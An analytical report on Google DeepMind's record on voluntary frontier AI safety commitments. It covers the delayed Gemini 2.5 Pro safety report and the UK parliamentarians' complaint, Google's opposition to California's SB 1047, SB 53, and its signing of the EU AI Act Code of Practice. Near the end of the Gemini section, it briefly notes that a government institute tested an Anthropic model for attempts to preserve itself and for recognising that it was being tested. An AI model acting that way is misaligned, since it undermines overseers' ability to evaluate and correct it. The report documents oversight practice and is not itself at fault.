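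Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, because it still failed most of the hard challenges. But the model had passed the alert threshold, and Google thought a revision might reach the critical level within months. In response, it planned to test more often and speed up work on safeguards. When Google updated the model in May, it repeated some of the cyber tests and reached the same conclusion.

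So the alert worked as designed, and Google disclosed that it had been triggered. But Google did not publish the score that triggers the alert or the score that indicates a critical level, so outsiders can't tell how close Gemini 2.5 Pro came to that level. Under the Seoul commitments, it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold, but only Google can make that assessment for this model.

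Version 3.0 made this harder by replacing the tenfold cut in cost with "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A critic could try to measure a tenfold saving, though Google DeepMind describes the new definitions as sharper, and harm is what matters in the end. Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, both reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to the model card that ConductAtlas reproduces. Both came out after the definition changed, so "not reached" may not mean what it did before.

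### Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to August 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google published nothing about safety tests. Within days, it opened the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, saying it wanted to reach more of them "asap", TIME later reported.

On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told *Fortune* that the laboratory had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the report had not been published because the release was experimental. She said such releases were meant to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and that Google would publish a model card at the production launch. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is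 missing a key safety report*, also asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model, but Google did not answer.

Google published the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The safety results were mostly automated comparisons with an older model. They showed, for example, that Gemini 2.5 Pro broke Google's content rules slightly less often. Google said it had run tests under the Frontier Safety Framework, but gave no results for them and did not mention outside testers.

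Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He suspected either that Google had not finished its safety tests or that it had a new policy of withholding results until full release. Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would publish a fuller report "once per model family" (*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025).

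On 28 April, 34 days after release, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included the cyber results. The new version mentioned "third party external testers" but did not name them or report their findings. A longer technical report followed in late June.

The parliamentarians' letter is dated 29 August. PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, organised it, and its volunteers had emailed their representatives to ask for signatures. The press reported 60 signatories, and the page of PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Among them are the former defence secretary Des Browne and the internet safety campaigner Beeban Kidron. They accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" and made three demands:

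- define a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- publish a timetable for safety reports on all future models;
- state, for each release, which government bodies and other outsiders tested the model, and when.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson said its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google told TIME that AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March, although readers would naturally take the spokesperson's statement to mean that AISI had tested it before launch. Google also named three private testers, the same firms that later assessed Gemini 3.

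### Does the text support the charge?

Google rather than Google DeepMind signed in Seoul, but the laboratory's spokesperson accepted the commitments as its own, so nothing turns on that here.

The governments did not define "deploy", but in ordinary language a company has deployed a model once anyone can use it. Doshi's distinction already had a basis in version 2.0 of the framework, which required approval of a safety case only before "general availability", meaning public release "intended for production use" and without significant restrictions on users or uses. Google could say that an experimental model was not intended for production. But that definition applies to Google's internal procedure and can't change what 16 companies promised two governments. Doshi also defended experimental releases as limited, but this release did not stay limited for long. SecurityBrief US reported that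 Google planned to give Gemini 2.5 Pro's Deep Think mode to trusted testers and run more safety tests before wide release, which matched the approach Doshi described.

The parliamentarians are therefore right about deployment, but that alone does not establish a breach of paragraph I, which requires a company to *assess* risks before deploying a model. Google says it did. Bankston's suspicion that the tests were unfinished was reasonable in April, but nobody has produced evidence for it. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that lets the public discover when the brakes fail, but this assumes that Google had not tested the model before releasing it.

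Paragraph I also says that companies "should" consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google could not have considered AISI's results when it decided to launch, because AISI did not yet have the model. But the wording gives Google a lot of discretion, and Britain is not its home government. PauseAI's background document, *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, alleges only that Google violated the "spirit" of this paragraph, which seems fair.

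The missing report falls under both paragraph VII and the pledge to "publicly report" capabilities and limitations. Labelling a model "experimental" is not among the permitted reasons for withholding information. But the commitments set no deadline, so a report published 34 days after release is hard to call a breach. The White House reporting promise would have been a better basis for this complaint, although it has no deadline either. The letter is also somewhat unfair about what Google eventually published. Its signatories describe a "minimal" model card a month after release, but the 28 April version has detailed results from Google's own tests. They are right that it has almost nothing about external tests.

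The letter relies mainly on paragraph VIII. PauseAI reads it as a duty to name the government testers of each model, and calls Google's silence an explicit violation. The wording fits a duty to give a general account of how a company works with outsiders at least as well. It refers to "the process" of assessing "models and systems" in the plural, and the same sentence covers the adequacy of the company's framework, which is not specific to any model. On that reading, Google could have satisfied the paragraph with one published description.

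However, Google had probably not published a good enough description. Version 2.0 of the framework mentions external evaluators only as an option, gives governments no part in testing and leaves reviews of the framework's implementation to an internal council. Google's earlier documents described outside testing of older models, but a reader in April 2025 could not tell from them whether any government still tested Gemini. Journalists asked, and Google would not say until August. Because the commitment includes the words "if at all", Google could acceptably have answered that no government tested the model before release. The lack of an adequate description is the strongest part of the charge, and on either reading Google probably fell short for five months.

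Its answer in August repaired most of that failure, though it did not mention the US institute, which belonged to Google's actual home government.

### Other companies, and Google's later reports

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was also concerned about other companies and had focused on Google because DeepMind is in London. The delays TIME and *Fortune* reported suggest that Google was not unusually bad:

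| Model | Safety report |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research, February 2025 | 22 days after release |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Short card after 22 days; dangerous-capability results after 34 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1, April 2025 | None planned; OpenAI said it was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI Grok 4, July 2025 | None by 29 August |
| OpenAI GPT-5, August 2025 | Same day |

OpenAI's first delay was the same length as Google's, and xAI's was longer. This somewhat weakens the letter's claim that Google was "among the first to abandon" the standards, but not its claim that Google had fallen below them. Miller concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for regulation instead.

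Google has since become quicker to publish safety reports. It launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and dated the model's separate Frontier Safety Framework report that same month, so the wait was at most 12 days. The framework has also moved towards the parliamentarians' definition of deployment. Version 3.0, published 24 days after the letter, replaced "general availability" with "external deployments", which version 3.1 defines as releases to anyone outside Google. Staff must now assess a new frontier model before the first such release, though an internal body may waive this for releases to a small group of trusted testers. An "experimental" launch to the whole public would now require this assessment. The letter may have contributed to these changes, but the safety chapter of the EU code, which Google had signed that summer, is at least as likely a cause.

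The framework still sets no timetable for publishing reports, and Google has been inconsistent about naming government testers. It named AISI when it launched Gemini 3, but the safety report named no outside testers. The blogger thezvi found this disappointing and argued that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts on release day. Anthropic has disclosed more. According to the Future of Life Institute, it named AISI as a tester of an early version of one of its models, gave the date of access as 22 September 2025, and listed what AISI examined, including whether the model tried to preserve itself and whether it could tell that it was being tested.

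## Positions on binding law: California's SB 1047 and the EU Code of Practice

Before the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google had opposed one attempt to turn safety pledges into law. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Google lobbied against it, and California's governor vetoed it that September. In July 2025, however, Google signed the voluntary code that accompanies the European Union's AI Act, which was already in force.

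### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the June version, training the most advanced models of the time had taken about a tenth as many calculations. The bill therefore targeted the next generation of models, which only Google and a few other companies could afford to build.

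Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The protocol would have had to specify the tests the developer would run and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The shutdown requirement would have applied only to copies the developer controlled.

Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes the model committed autonomously, as well as other harms of similar severity. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and had to report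 any safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours.

Wiener amended the bill substantially in August. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, describes the version that passed:

| | June 2024 version | Version passed in August |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid it |
| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division, plus the attorney general | Attorney general |
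| Audits | Auditor's certificate needed before release, from 2028 | Annual outside audit |
| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | No criminal penalty |
| Civil penalties | Up to 10% of a model's development cost for a first violation, up to 30% for later ones | Only in limited circumstances, such as actual harm to people or property |

The most important change is in the legal standard, from reasonable assurance to reasonable care. Reasonable assurance requires a company to vouch for the result, whereas reasonable care, the ordinary test in negligence cases, requires it to take sensible precautions.

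The fines would not have worried Google much. Under the June version, Google could have been fined up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one if the model had cost $200 million to develop, excluding labour. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024. Damages or a court order to stop using a model would have been larger risks.

### The case Google made

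Google told lawmakers in a letter that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", as quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025), Google also argued that the safety rules would burden developers and stifle innovation, that state requirements for testing before release could fragment regulation, and that California should align with federal efforts.

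Google wrote this before the August amendments, about an earlier version of the bill than the one that reached the governor. *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025) gives Google's registered position as "Oppose Unless Amended". The amendments evidently did not satisfy Google, because Kohler still listed it among the opponents in September, alongside Meta and OpenAI.

Google also had an interest in the bill as a cloud provider. The bill would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, ask what it was for, keep records for seven years and be able to shut the work down.

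Much of the public argument against SB 1047 came from trade associations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents Google, Amazon and Meta, had registered its opposition by June. In September, CCIA (2024) joined a coalition asking for a veto and argued that the harm would go "far beyond 'Big Tech'", to startups and researchers who build on the largest models. The Chamber of Progress, another trade group, had argued in June that the bill would entrench the largest AI companies, which would mean that Google was opposing a bill that would have protected it from competitors.

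The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, sent to legislators after some amendments to the bill, gives the fullest version of the industry's argument. It compares an AI developer to an engine maker that is held responsible for every dangerous car anyone builds with its engine, and claims that SB 1047 would make the developer "automatically liable". That claim is hard to reconcile with the bill's duty of reasonable care. The comparison is fairer for companies that publish their models' weights, since they cannot control what others do with them. Google does not publish the weights of its main Gemini models.

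To support a national approach, the Chamber also noted that many of its members had signed the White House commitments. There is a good argument for one national rule over many state rules, and Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law that replaced his, but Congress had not passed one. The White House had described its commitments as a step towards binding obligations, while the industry was citing them as a reason to reject a binding bill.

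### Had Google already promised to do this?

The Assembly committee called the requirements "not onerous", partly because the risk assessments broadly matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement". For Google, this was largely true of the safety work itself. The White House commitments already covered testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting unreleased weights. In Seoul, Google had promised to assess models before deployment and to withhold any model whose risks it could not bring below its thresholds. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework served much of the same purpose as the bill's written protocol. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic noted the same parallels, citing Google DeepMind's framework among others, and said that an amended bill need not unduly burden developers.

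Other duties were new. Google had not promised to:

- maintain the ability to shut down a model after release;
- report incidents to a government within 72 hours;
- hire an auditor to check its compliance every year;
- check the identity of customers training very large models on its cloud.

Google had also not agreed to face penalties or lawsuits from the state. The Seoul commitments let Google judge for itself whether a risk was reasonable. Under SB 1047, the legislature would have defined the harms, and a court could have overruled that judgement.

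The committee was right about the work, but it made the bill sound like a smaller change than it was. Its argument also suggests that Google objected mainly to enforcement, since compliance should have been fairly cheap if Google was already doing most of the work. Google did not describe its objection that way, but Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, told The Markup that "liability is alien to tech" and that this was what worried the companies.

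The industry had a better argument about uncertainty. The California Chamber of Commerce asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if its developer could not totally rule out a critical harm. Courts answer similar questions about other dangerous products, and "reasonable" has never meant eliminating all risk. But courts can usually look to settled industry practice, and frontier AI developers had little in 2024. The bill partly addressed this concern by requiring the attorney general to consider the quality of a developer's protocol, though a company would still have had to guess what a court would accept.

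### The employees' statement and the veto

On 9 September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including Google DeepMind, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047 (Improve the News, *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter*). They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, and that it was feasible and appropriate for companies to test for those risks and adopt reasonable safeguards. The signatories were a small share of the industry's staff and spoke only for themselves. But some of them knew how this testing works, so their view that it was feasible deserves some weight against the Chamber's claim in June that parts of the bill might be technically infeasible.

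The bill also protected employees who reported dangers to the state. Google declined to comment on those provisions when The Markup asked.

The state Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 9, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings, and warned that smaller models could be just as dangerous. The Chamber had similarly complained that it equated size with risk. Google thanked Newsom and said it looked forward to working with him and the federal government on appropriate safeguards. Wiener responded in a statement from his office that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

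### The narrower bill, SB 53

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. According to the California Legislature, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and protect whistleblowers. EPIC, a privacy group, calls it a "pared down version" of SB 1047. The law does not require audits and caps fines at $1 million per violation. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener said the bill codified voluntary commitments that Google and others had already made, a description that fits SB 53 much better than SB 1047.

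Google seems to have stayed out of the public argument over SB 53. *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* gives positions for Anthropic (in favour), OpenAI (against) and Meta (mildly favourable once the bill had passed), but none for Google. The same survey lists Google as a supporter of a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which could have blocked bills like SB 53. In New York, CCIA and Tech:NYC, which both represent Google, asked the governor to veto a similar bill, the RAISE Act.

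### How the EU code relates to the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, came into force in August 2024. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. All providers must document their models and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold.

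The Act states these duties briefly. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out one detailed way to meet them. It has three chapters:

- **Transparency.** Providers complete a standard form about each model, covering matters such as its design, training data and energy use. They give regulators the information on request and pass some of it to businesses that build on the model.
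- **Copyright.** Providers obey websites' machine-readable instructions not to collect their content, do not bypass paywalls, take steps to stop models reproducing protected works, and handle complaints from rights holders.
- **Safety and security.** This chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers write a safety framework and assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, generally before its release, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

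The safety chapter also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. Those exceptions could be large. Even so, the requirement is firmer than Google DeepMind's own framework, under which outside testing is largely optional.

A case like Gemini 2.5 Pro would go differently under these rules, because regulators would normally have a safety report by launch. Calling the release "experimental" would not remove the duty to report, since the Act covers models that a company supplies free of charge. The public might still not have a report by then, because the code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

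### From criticism to signature

In 2022 and 2023, while the EU AI Act was still a proposal, Google lobbied EU institutions not to classify general-purpose models as "high-risk", which would have brought stricter duties. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google argued that regulation should apply instead to the businesses that put models to particular uses. Opponents of SB 1047 made a similar argument, that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses rather than the development of models. The final Act did not label general-purpose models high-risk, but it gave them their own category and duties.

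In early 2025 Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told Politico that the drafting of the EU code was a "step in the wrong direction". On 30 July, three days before the AI Act's duties began to apply, he announced that Google would sign. He said the final version was better, but that the Act and the code still risked slowing the development and use of AI in Europe. He was concerned about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

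Walker's concern about copyright has the most substance. EU law already lets rights holders opt their works out of data mining, but the code adds detailed duties about how companies collect data and what their models produce. His concern about approvals is less clear, because neither the Act nor the code makes a company wait for the AI Office's permission to release a model. He may have meant the time needed for outside evaluations and reports. The Act requires regulators to keep trade secrets confidential, so Google has to trust the AI Office with sensitive information but does not have to show it to competitors.

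OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, objecting that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google had similar complaints to Meta's but signed anyway.

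### What the signature changes

Meta still has to obey the Act, as does xAI in the areas covered by the chapters it did not sign. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, but companies that have not signed must demonstrate that their own methods are adequate. The Commission has said it will expect these companies to explain their methods, for example by comparing them with the code, and that it may send them more requests for information. With signatories, it will focus on whether they follow the code, and it may take their commitments into account when setting a fine.

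For the first year this made little difference, because the Commission could not yet enforce the duties. It also promised not to treat signatories as having broken the code if they didn't implement all of it immediately. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On Alphabet's 2024 revenue, 3% would be about $10.5 billion. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

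The Commission can still find that Google has broken the Act even though it signed the code, and a signatory that fails to follow the code will find it harder to argue that it complied with the Act. Google could withdraw, but it would then be in the same position as Meta, which did not sign.

### Why oppose one and sign the other?

Like SB 1047, the EU rules require a written safety framework, an assessment before release, outside scrutiny and prompt incident reports. They apply at a lower threshold and carry much higher maximum fines. If Google had objected to SB 1047 only because of the burden, it should have found the EU rules more objectionable.

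Google may have found the EU code easier to sign because it prefers the European design. A single set of rules for 27 countries avoids the fragmentation Google complained about in California. The code also describes in some detail what will count as compliance, whereas SB 1047 would have left much of that to the courts.

But Google also faced different choices in the two cases. Opposition could stop SB 1047, which was eventually vetoed. By July 2025, refusing to sign the EU code would have left every duty in the Act in place and made it harder for Google to show that it complied. Google's earlier lobbying in Brussels supports this second explanation, because the company opposed stricter duties there too while the Act was still a proposal.
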